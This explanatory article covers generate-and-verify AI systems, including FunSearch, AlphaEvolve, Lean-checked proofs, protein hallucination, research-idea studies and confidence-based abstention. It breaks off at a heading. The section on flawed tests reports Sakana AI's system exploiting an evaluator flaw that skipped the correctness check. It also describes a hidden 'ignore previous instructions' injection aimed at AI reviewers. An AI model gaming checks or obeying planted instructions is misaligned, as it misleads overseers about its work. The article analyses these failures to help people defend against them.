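In December 2023, Google DeepMind announced FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes many short programs and a computer runs each one to see how well it works. Google DeepMind (2023) presented it as a way to use language models' creativity despite their hallucinations, by building only on their best ideas. Most of the programs can be useless without misleading anyone, because the system discards the useless ones before a person sees them.

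### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, from a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points form a line. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. The grid has nine points in two dimensions and 6,561 in eight. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions, nobody knows the maximum, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 points.

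Finding a large cap set is hard because there are 2^6561 sets of points to choose from, but checking one is easy. Any two points have exactly one third point that completes their line, so a program only has to check whether each pair's third point is also in the set. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in a moment.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, had the model write code that builds a cap set, rather than asking for a list of points. The system works in a loop:

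1. The researchers write a fixed program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. They leave one part open, the function that gives each point its priority.
2. The system shows the model some of the best versions of this function so far and asks for a new one.
3. A computer runs the program with the new function, and the system discards it if it crashes or takes too long.
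4. The program's score is the size of the cap set it builds.
5. The system stores the program in one of several separate groups, called islands. From time to time it clears the weakest islands and restarts them with programs from the others.
6. The system picks programs from an island, and the cycle repeats.

The fixed program never completes a line, so a bad idea from the model can make the cap set small but not invalid. Separating the programs into islands preserves variety. In a single group, descendants of an early leader could crowd out a different approach that needed more time to improve.

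FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. Anyone can check those points without trusting the language model.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs and a wider range of problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two parts, a generator that "mutates" some of the better programs found so far and an evaluator that scores the results. To start the system, the user writes a description of the problem, a simple first program and, normally, the evaluator.

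*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores each new program, and returns only correct programs with high scores to its database. To keep the programs varied, it can use islands or a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind. For example, a short program that scores 90 can be kept alongside a long one that scores 95, and a later change may improve the short one more.

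Google DeepMind reported trying AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One of the new results was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires when applied repeatedly. These percentages count problems, and individual programs must fail far more often, since a single problem can take thousands of attempts.

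Other groups have built systems similar to AlphaEvolve. One of them, the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison is loose because the two systems had different computing budgets, but it suggests that the method does not depend on one company's model.

The evaluator runs quickly, but writing a good one can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts worked with AlphaEvolve. The system handled the search, while much of the experts' work went into specifying what they wanted. They spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the scoring rules that guided the system towards valid solutions.

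Kalavasis and colleagues proved that examples marked as wrong can let a generator be both valid and broad. Failed programs are such examples, but AlphaEvolve makes little direct use of them because its database keeps the successes.

### How a test's mistakes add up

The test for cap sets makes no mistakes, but most tests do. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and a test passes 95% of the good ones. On average, 9.5 good proposals pass, so the share of passing proposals that are good depends almost entirely on how many of the 990 bad ones also pass.

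| Share of bad proposals that pass | Good survivors | Bad survivors | Share of survivors that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |

If about 1% of proposals are good, a test that is right 95% of the time about both good and bad proposals will accept about five bad ones for every good one. Rejecting a few good proposals does much less harm, because the generator can make more.

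A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two such tests in a row, each passing 95% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones, leave about 9.0 good and 2.5 bad, so 78% of the survivors are good. If the second test passes exactly the same proposals as the first, the share of good ones stays at 16%. Using a second language model as the judge has this weakness, since models often make the same errors.

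The test has to be more accurate when the generator has more freedom. If more variety reduces the number of good proposals from ten in 1,000 to one, about half of the proposals that pass will be bad, even if the test passes only 0.1% of bad ones.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can get very close to a perfect test by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof against basic rules of logic. The kernel does not use a language model. Programmers have written versions of it in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

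A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, put this system to an extreme test in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, which is far too much for anyone to read. A day later, a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared the proof correct after four checks:

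1. **The statement means what it should.** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted its wording.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib.
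4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

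A short spike in bug discoveries in 2026 prompted these precautions. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people found these bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner, who created con-leche, says Lean's developers responded by encouraging more checkers, of which there are now 36, and by working on formally verified ones.

### What a formal proof certifies

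Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator wrote "two whole numbers" instead of "two primes", Lean would accept a one-line proof, because every such number is 1 plus the number before it, but the proof would have no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. A statement with contradictory assumptions, such as a number that is both above and below 2, is just as worthless, because anything can be proved from such assumptions.

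This is why the first and third checks on the Riemann proof were necessary. People still had to read one short statement and the definitions behind it, but not the 17 million lines.

A written proof that accompanies the Lean code needs a separate check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for this proof in Lean, Astra produced a different one that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, but the written proof they had supplied was still wrong.

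They found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, along with a Lean version. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different argument. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

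Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the main result is probably correct. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in other work can't rely on the Lean check for it and has to read the written argument.

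The paper also proves that faithfully translating mathematical text in general is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so none can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Experts can still confirm that a particular statement was translated correctly, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis.

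### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If each family corresponds to about one problem, the published results cover around 9% of the problems. The other 91% may include some that the model solved but whose solutions OpenAI thought too minor to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called on OpenAI to publish the problems that the model couldn't solve.

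About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated math manuscripts have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). When it released the manuscripts, OpenAI said some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

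Errors turned up within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* and other recent articles on the same page. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the sign error to OpenAI's internal audit, but Infobae attributes it to outside experts.

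The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The share with errors is probably higher, because few people could have read much of the release in a day. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

Independent checking has been slow, partly because the manuscripts are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the release, and its output described at least one of the major results as "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence, because language models can be wrong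 about proofs.

A true result doesn't guarantee a sound manuscript either. One of the 722 manuscripts claims that the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann Hypothesis, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The full hypothesis implies this, so Alpöge's proof settled the claim in November, but it didn't confirm the argument in OpenAI's manuscript.

Even a correct proof may repeat known work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a Lean check doesn't establish that a result is new or important. OpenAI had run into this problem with a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Readers who took those results as evidence of the model's originality would have overestimated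 it, even if the proofs were valid.

Outsiders also need access to a proof to check it. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists rely on has a sound mathematical basis. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, so mathematicians outside the committee can't check it.

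### Proteins designed by "hallucination"

Biologists call one method of designing new proteins "hallucination," by analogy with Google's DeepDream, a program that altered images to strengthen patterns a neural network detected in them. This differs from the usual sense of the word in AI, because nobody presents the designs as facts.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The method starts with a random chain, and a network called trRosetta predicts its shape from the sequence of amino acids. The first prediction is blurred, with no clear shape. The program changes an amino acid, predicts the shape again, and usually keeps the change if the prediction is sharper. After many rounds, it has a sequence that the network predicts will fold into a definite shape. *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* describes a later version of this search, in which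 the network's confidence in its prediction is again part of the score.

Only a laboratory test can determine whether a designed protein folds into its predicted structure. The researchers who introduced the method put genes for 129 of their designs into bacteria and reported in *Nature* in 2021 that 27 of the resulting proteins, or 21%, were well behaved in solution and gave measurements consistent with the predicted structure. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, a review, gives 62, or 48%, which may reflect a less strict count. By either count, more than half of the designs failed, although the network had predicted a clear structure for each.

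The successes could be both accurate and original. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, designed structures made of several identical proteins. They determined the crystal structures of seven, which typically deviated from the design by 0.6 ångströms, less than half the length of an ordinary carbon-carbon bond. All seven differed considerably from previously solved structures. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because researchers can only get crystal structures from designs that already behave well.

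Later designs passed computer checks much more often. *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* reports that 21,021 of roughly 28,000 ring-shaped designs scored well on several programs that predict folding. With an older method, 0.39% of designs had passed on a simpler problem. The new sequences were unrelated to those of natural proteins. But prediction programs are cheaper and less reliable than laboratory tests, and a search for high scores can select designs that the programs score too highly. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides* warns that its method may generate "adversarial" sequences, which score well but lack the desired properties.

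### How generators exploit a flawed test

A generator can exploit a test without intending to cheat. Suppose one program in 100,000 triggers a bug in the evaluator and gets a very high score. The bug would rarely matter if the test were used once on 1,000 proposals, but over a million proposals, about ten programs will trigger it. The system ranks them at the top, prompts the model for variations on them, and stores those too. Soon, most of the surviving programs may depend on the bug. The fixed error rates in the earlier arithmetic are therefore too optimistic for a system that keeps searching for high scores.

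In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics chips, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers reran some of the code and could not reproduce the gains. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results, and said it had tightened the evaluation.

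Language models used as judges have another weakness, because the text they evaluate can contain instructions to them. Retraction Watch describes a published paper with a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to ignore their previous instructions and give the paper a good review. It was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. A person presumably put it there, but a generator rewarded by a model judge could arrive at similar wording through trial and error.

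Lean has held up better so far. Breitner writes that people worried in 2026 that AI agents might exploit a checker bug instead of finding the proof, but that he had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

The best protection is a second test that plays no part in the search. For protein designers, this is a laboratory experiment, because the results never reach the program that changes the amino acids. Software developers can hold back some test cases until the end, or compare the new program with a slow version they know is correct.

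### Where good tests exist

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the Lean proofs all come from fields where a computer can test the outputs. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses of AlphaEvolve, including data-centre scheduling and circuit design. In these too, a program can measure how well a proposal performs.

| Field | Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical constructions, such as cap sets | A short program checks every condition | Whether the problem is worth solving |
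| Theorems with formal proofs | Lean's kernel and independent checkers | A statement that doesn't say what people meant, or a result that is already known |
| Faster software | Run the program, time it and compare its results with correct ones | Errors on inputs that the test leaves out |
| Protein design | Make the protein and measure its structure | Whether the protein does anything useful |

The generator can vary more freely when its outputs are quick to test. A system can test a million bad programs if each takes a second to run on one of many computers. A laboratory may need weeks to make and measure a batch of proteins, so designers use prediction programs to choose a hundred or so candidates, and accept that those programs will reject some good ones.

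The conjecture that protein P protects protein Q from heat is closer to the laboratory case. An experiment could test it, but a scientist with a thousand such conjectures would have the resources to test only a few, and would have to choose those before knowing which were true.

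## What can be done with new ideas that nobody can yet check?

A strict factual check can't distinguish a new idea from a fabrication. Suppose a model writes two sentences about protein P: "P may protect Q from heat" and "A 2019 experiment showed that P protects Q from heat." If nobody has tested the idea, a search will find no supporting document for either sentence.

But the missing document is evidence against only one of them. If the 2019 experiment exists, a good search should find it. Suppose the system starts out giving the experiment a 50% chance of existing, and its search finds 95% of real papers. After an empty search, that chance falls to about 5%. The conjecture might have a 15% chance of being true before the search and still have about 15% afterwards, because the literature would be silent about an untested idea whether it was true or false. (An idea so obvious that someone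 has probably tried it is an exception, since failed experiments often go unpublished.)

Using a language model as the judge may add to the bias against new ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and give less weight to novelty than expert reviews do.

### Comparing a model's ideas with published research

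One way to test whether a model can produce new ideas is to check whether any of its ideas match ones first published after its training data ends. A match suggests that the model reached an idea it couldn't have copied and that researchers thought was worth publishing. It doesn't show that the idea is right, and among thousands of generated ideas, some will match later papers by luck.

Results also depend heavily on how closely an idea has to match. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) used checklists to compare ideas from automated research systems with the decisions in human papers. The best idea for each paper matched 42% of the checklist items about the research problem, but only 16% about the gap in existing research and 12% about the method. Across all the generated ideas, these figures fell to 24%, 5% and 5%. So the systems often found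 the right general problem but not what the human researchers did about it. But an idea that differs from the paper could still be just as good.

### Experts rated the model's ideas as more novel

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, maths and uncertainty. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which ones people had written.

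On a scale from 1 to 10, the experts gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This gap of about 0.45 standard deviations, calculated from the published scores, was statistically significant. The model's ideas scored lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was significant.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) cautions that the study compared two processes for generating and selecting ideas, because the model's ideas came from extensive sampling while each person contributed one.

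The ratings were also unreliable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter. Guessing would give 50%. The reviewers were mostly rating how interesting an idea sounded, since their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

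### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas worked by randomly assigning one idea from the first study to each of 43 recruited researchers. The researchers carried out 19 human ideas and 24 of the model's, spending an average of 103 hours on each, and wrote short papers about the results. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews.

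| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, after execution | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, by an extra 1.0 to 1.8 points. The model's ideas ended up with lower scores than the human ones, but with only 43 projects, the final differences were not statistically significant.

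Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see when the experiments showed no such improvements, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. In six projects, the researchers replaced a human evaluation that the model had proposed with an automatic one to save time and money, but leaving out those projects did not change the conclusions.

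Part of the fall may be statistical, because ideas that score well partly by luck tend to score lower the next time. The 24 ideas began with an average overall score of 5.38, while all the ideas that the model had ranked highest in the first study averaged 4.83. A second set, which Chenglei Si picked by hand from the model's output, averaged 5.32. This effect could explain perhaps half a point of the nearly two-point fall.

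The scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the excitement scores for the model's ideas were moderately negatively correlated. The earlier scores would therefore have given a laboratory little help in deciding which of the model's ideas to test.

### Other fields and newer models

Both studies used a 2024 model and covered one kind of computer science. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics research with human research and found that the human research scored higher, by 2.23 standard deviations for the quality of ideas and 0.90 for the quality of execution. This is the opposite of how reviewers judged the NLP proposals, but closer to the results after those proposals were carried out.

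A much larger survey covers biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 who took part favoured probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones. They are a small, self-selected share of those invited, but their preference suggests that human reviewers can also filter out new ideas.

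The survey also found that models proposed null hypotheses, such as "P has no effect on Q", far less often than people did. Hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as those from human authors, whereas those from older kinds of model resembled one another. The reasoning models' variety is an improvement on the 2024 system, whose 4,000 ideas per topic included only about 200 distinct ones. Widely used automatic measures of novelty agreed only weakly with the experts' judgments, which is a reason for caution about any large set of ideas scored by software.

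### Is the output mostly noise?

The main argument for discarding ideas that nobody can yet check is that testing them takes too long. A model can easily write 4,000 ideas, but testing only the 200 distinct ones, at 103 hours each, would take 20,600 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. If reading a proposal reveals little about whether it will succeed, most of that time would go to ideas that fail.

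Many generated ideas stay too close to existing work, rather than scattering at random as the word "noise" suggests. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how far ideas moved from the papers they started from. AI-generated ideas averaged a distance of 0.322, while later human papers that cited the same starting papers averaged 0.410. The difference was significant in all twelve scientific fields studied.

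Several researchers argue for keeping hallucinated output so that it can be tested or repaired. *Genesis* (2024), which describes a project to automate systems biology research, suggests that some hallucinations may be probable new hypotheses that laboratory experiments can test. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility of treating hallucinations as conjectures, which a language model would filter and rank for testing. In *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, Galitsky (2026) proposes repairing flawed explanations instead of deleting them. The method combines practical constraints with abduction (reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation). Galitsky reports that it produced more feasible inventions on a dataset built for the purpose.

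*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) introduces a benchmark that separates "intelligent" hallucinations from "defective" ones, and cites "hallucinated" proteins that were stable in experiments. But the best-known proteins of this kind came from a network that predicts protein shapes, not from a language model, and a laboratory tested them. This evidence supports keeping strange candidates in fields that have a reliable test, but not in every field.

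Using a language model to filter ideas also has problems. In the 2024 study, the best automatic judge agreed with the experts' ranking 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Bao and colleagues found that newer judges gave most hypotheses similar, fairly high ratings and strongly favoured model-written ones for novelty. A judge that they trained on experts' preferences did up to 27% better than leading models and agreed with experts more than reviewers agreed with each other. But the execution study suggests that experts' preferences are a poor guide to which ideas work.

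The execution study is also the best evidence that the model's output isn't noise. After 100 hours of work, the model's ideas scored only 0.2 to 0.7 points below those of experts, and noise would have scored much lower. But these ideas had been selected from thousands, so the result supports keeping a filtered set rather than everything a model generates.

### Labelling conjectures

The easiest option is to mark an idea as untested. *Improving Scientific Hypothesis Generation with Knowledge Grounded Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system, KG-CoI, that gives each hypothesis a confidence score. The system checks each step of the model's reasoning against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a gene and a disease. A low score means that the system found no support in the graph for most of the steps, so the hypothesis calls for extra caution.

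Labeling an idea as untested may not be enough. The reviewers in the 2024 study knew that every proposal was untested, but they still gave the model's ideas scores that later fell. A more informative label would state which premises the system has confirmed, which step is a guess, and what result would disprove the guess.

### Checking the premises but not the leap

KnowHD, a system described in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2025), splits the reasoning behind a hypothesis into single claims and looks for support for each one in biomedical papers, a knowledge graph, or both. For the conjecture about P and Q, the claims might be:

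- P and Q occur in the same part of the cell.
- Heat damages Q.
- Cells make more P when they are hot.
- P can bind to damaged proteins.
- Therefore, P protects Q from heat.

The first four claims are premises that a database or paper could confirm, and the fifth is the leap. The check has to score only the premises. If it scored the conjecture by the share of all five claims that were supported, the conjecture could get at most 80%, while a restatement of five known facts would get 100%. A cut-off of 90% would then reject every new idea with four premises, even when all four were correct.

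Checking premises can remove false conjectures, but most of those left may still be false. Suppose each of the four premises has an independent 90% chance of being true, and the leap has a 15% chance of being right if they all hold and no chance otherwise. Of 100 such conjectures, about 66 would have four true premises, and about 10 would be true. A perfect check of the premises would discard the 34 or so with a false premise and lose none of the true conjectures, raising the share that are true from about 10% to 15%.

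Real checks are less reliable than this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that knowledge graphs are incomplete, and that an idea can be new and consistent with the graph but biologically false. A graph can also contain a mistake that the whole field believes, and the check would then reject an idea that corrects it. For this reason, a person should review any premise that conflicts with the record, along with the conflicting evidence. A premise that cites a nonexistent paper can be deleted without review.

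The system should also check whether the idea is new. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes a tool that retrieves similar papers, ranks them by purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application, and compares the idea with the ten closest. The tool judged about 81% of ideas correctly, but it was tested on only 32.

### Choosing what to test first

When experts can't reliably predict which ideas will work, the time and money needed to test each one may be a better guide, because they are easier to estimate. Suppose a laboratory has 20 weeks for testing. It could test ten conjectures that take two weeks each and each have a 15% chance of being true, or two that take ten weeks each and each have a 30% chance. The first option would confirm 1.5 conjectures on average, and the second 0.6. The second would be better only if each of its successes were worth more than two and a half times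 as much as a success from the first.

The same reasoning applies to computer checks that come before an experiment. *HyGRAIL* (2026) describes a system where a small network trained on a knowledge graph scores every hypothesis. The system rejects those below one threshold and accepts those above another. It sends only the ambiguous ones to a language model, which reads the evidence and gives a verdict and a confidence level. This saves money, but the small network learned from known links, so it might reject an unusual hypothesis before the language model can examine it more carefully.

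Some fields can make tests much easier to run. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a model's research ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the scores. One task was to find a better way of training a small model to solve maths problems. The starting method reached 48.0% accuracy, and the best one found in ten rounds of search reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. The other task was to train a small language model faster. The system cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

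The experiment also shows a danger in favouring ideas that are easy to test. When the researchers used the scores as a reward to train the model that proposed ideas, its average idea improved but its best idea did not. The model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. A laboratory that always ran the easiest test could end up with a similarly narrow range of ideas.

### Keeping some low-confidence ideas

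The search method in that experiment kept its ideas varied by reserving part of each batch for entirely new ones. At first, half of each batch combined earlier successes, and the other half had to differ from a random sample of previous ideas, good or bad. The share of entirely new ideas shrank as the search went on.

A laboratory could likewise reserve a tenth of its tests for ideas that its filter rejected. Choosing these ideas at random would avoid reintroducing the biases of the people or models that rejected them. The tests would also help show how many good ideas the filter rejects, although a small sample can't rule out large losses. If a filter rejects 900 ideas and a laboratory tests 30 of them without success, the 900 could still include up to about 85 good ideas, at the usual 95% confidence level.

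## How should a system decide when to answer, check or abstain?

When a system answers questions or acts for a user, its decision to check a claim should depend on the effort of checking and the harm an error would do, as well as on its confidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of an AI agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. If the agent is about to ship routine printed documents, it should go ahead, because checking would be more trouble than a mistake. If it is about to ship something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it can't, even though its confidence is the same.

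A full decision procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what kind of passage it is. "P is found in the mitochondria" asserts a fact, "P may protect Q from heat" is a labelled guess, and a line in a short story is an invention. Only asserted facts, including the premises of a guess, go through the remaining steps.
2. Estimate the probability that the claim is true, and correct this estimate using the model's record on similar questions.
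3. Set the costs of a wrong answer, an abstention and a check.
4. Calculate the average result of answering, checking and abstaining, and choose the best.
5. After a check, update the confidence and choose again.

### A worked example

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. For 0.1 points, the system can run a check that catches 80% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones. It withholds any answer that the check rejects. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average scores are

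answer: p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

check: 0.95p − 4 × 0.2(1 − p) − 0.1 = 1.75p − 0.9

In the second line, 0.95p is the share of answers that are right and pass the check, and 0.2(1 − p) is the share that are wrong but pass.

| Confidence | Answer | Check | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.815 | 0 | Answer |
| 0.7 | −0.50 | 0.325 | 0 | Check |
| 0.2 | −3.00 | −0.55 | 0 | Abstain |

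The system should abstain when its confidence is below about 0.51, check when it is between 0.51 and 0.95, and answer directly when it is higher. Without a check, it should answer above 0.8, the threshold for a penalty of 4. Checking therefore lets the system give some answers between 0.51 and 0.8 that it would otherwise withhold, and catches some errors between 0.8 and 0.95.

Wang and colleagues build on a principle from decision theory, that information is useful only if it can change the decision. When the system's confidence is 0.99, an answer that fails this check still has an 86% chance of being right. That is above the 80% needed to answer, so the system should answer without checking. When its confidence is 0.2, passing the check raises the chance only to 54%, so the system should abstain without checking.

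### Changing the cost of an error

At a confidence of 0.7, answering is best if the penalty for an error is below about 0.56, and checking is best between 0.56 and 9.4. Above 9.4, the system should abstain without checking, because too many wrong answers would pass the check. Wang and colleagues proved that for any single imperfect check, the best choice moves from answering to checking to abstaining as the penalty rises, although a check that uses too many resources may never be the best choice. If the check makes no mistakes and uses few enough resources, it remains the best choice however high the penalty.

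Setting the penalty to zero, as for fiction, changes the scores to p for answering and 0.95p − 0.1 for checking. Answering then scores highest at every confidence above zero, because the check deducts 0.1 points and rejects some good passages without preventing any loss. These scores still understate the case for leaving fiction unchecked, since they give no credit for false lines that readers can enjoy. A factual check that rejects 80% of false statements would delete most of a short story.

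The penalty is zero only while readers know that the passage is invented. A false accusation against a real person can do harm even in a story. If the first step of the procedure mistakes a factual claim for fiction, the system will state the claim without checking it and, at a confidence of 0.2, lose an average of 3 points. The opposite mistake could lead the system to delete a story or a new hypothesis.

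### When the confidence is wrong

The next table uses the original penalty of 4, but the model's stated confidence differs from its real chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Real chance | What the system does | Average score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.7 | Answers | −0.50 | 0.325, by checking |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | Answers | −3.00 | 0, by abstaining |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | Checks | 0.815 | 0.90, by answering |
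| 0.2 | 0.98 | Abstains | 0 | 0.90, by answering |

Overconfidence does more damage than underconfidence here because the penalty for an error is four times the reward for a right answer. Some miscalibration does no harm because it doesn't change the decision. For example, if a model states 0.6 when its real chance of being right is 0.9, the answer is checked either way. A developer who distrusts a model's confidence can therefore check a wider range of answers, since the extra checking is a small burden compared with the errors it may catch.

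A different prompt can also reduce overconfidence. Wu and colleagues asked models for three candidate answers with a probability for each, then used the most probable answer. On SimpleQA, this raised Llama 3.3's average score under their rule from −2.97 to −0.25. Accuracy hardly changed, and the method needs only one response. Llama would still have scored higher by always abstaining, which earns zero.

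Confidence can even rank answers the wrong way round. *EVADE* (Raiaan and Fahad, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about medical images. On SLAKE, one of three question sets, the model got 70.7% right when it answered everything. A filter based on its confidence let through 46.4% of the answers, and only 59.6% of those were right. About 80% of the withheld answers must therefore have been right.

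### Systems that combine confidence with checking

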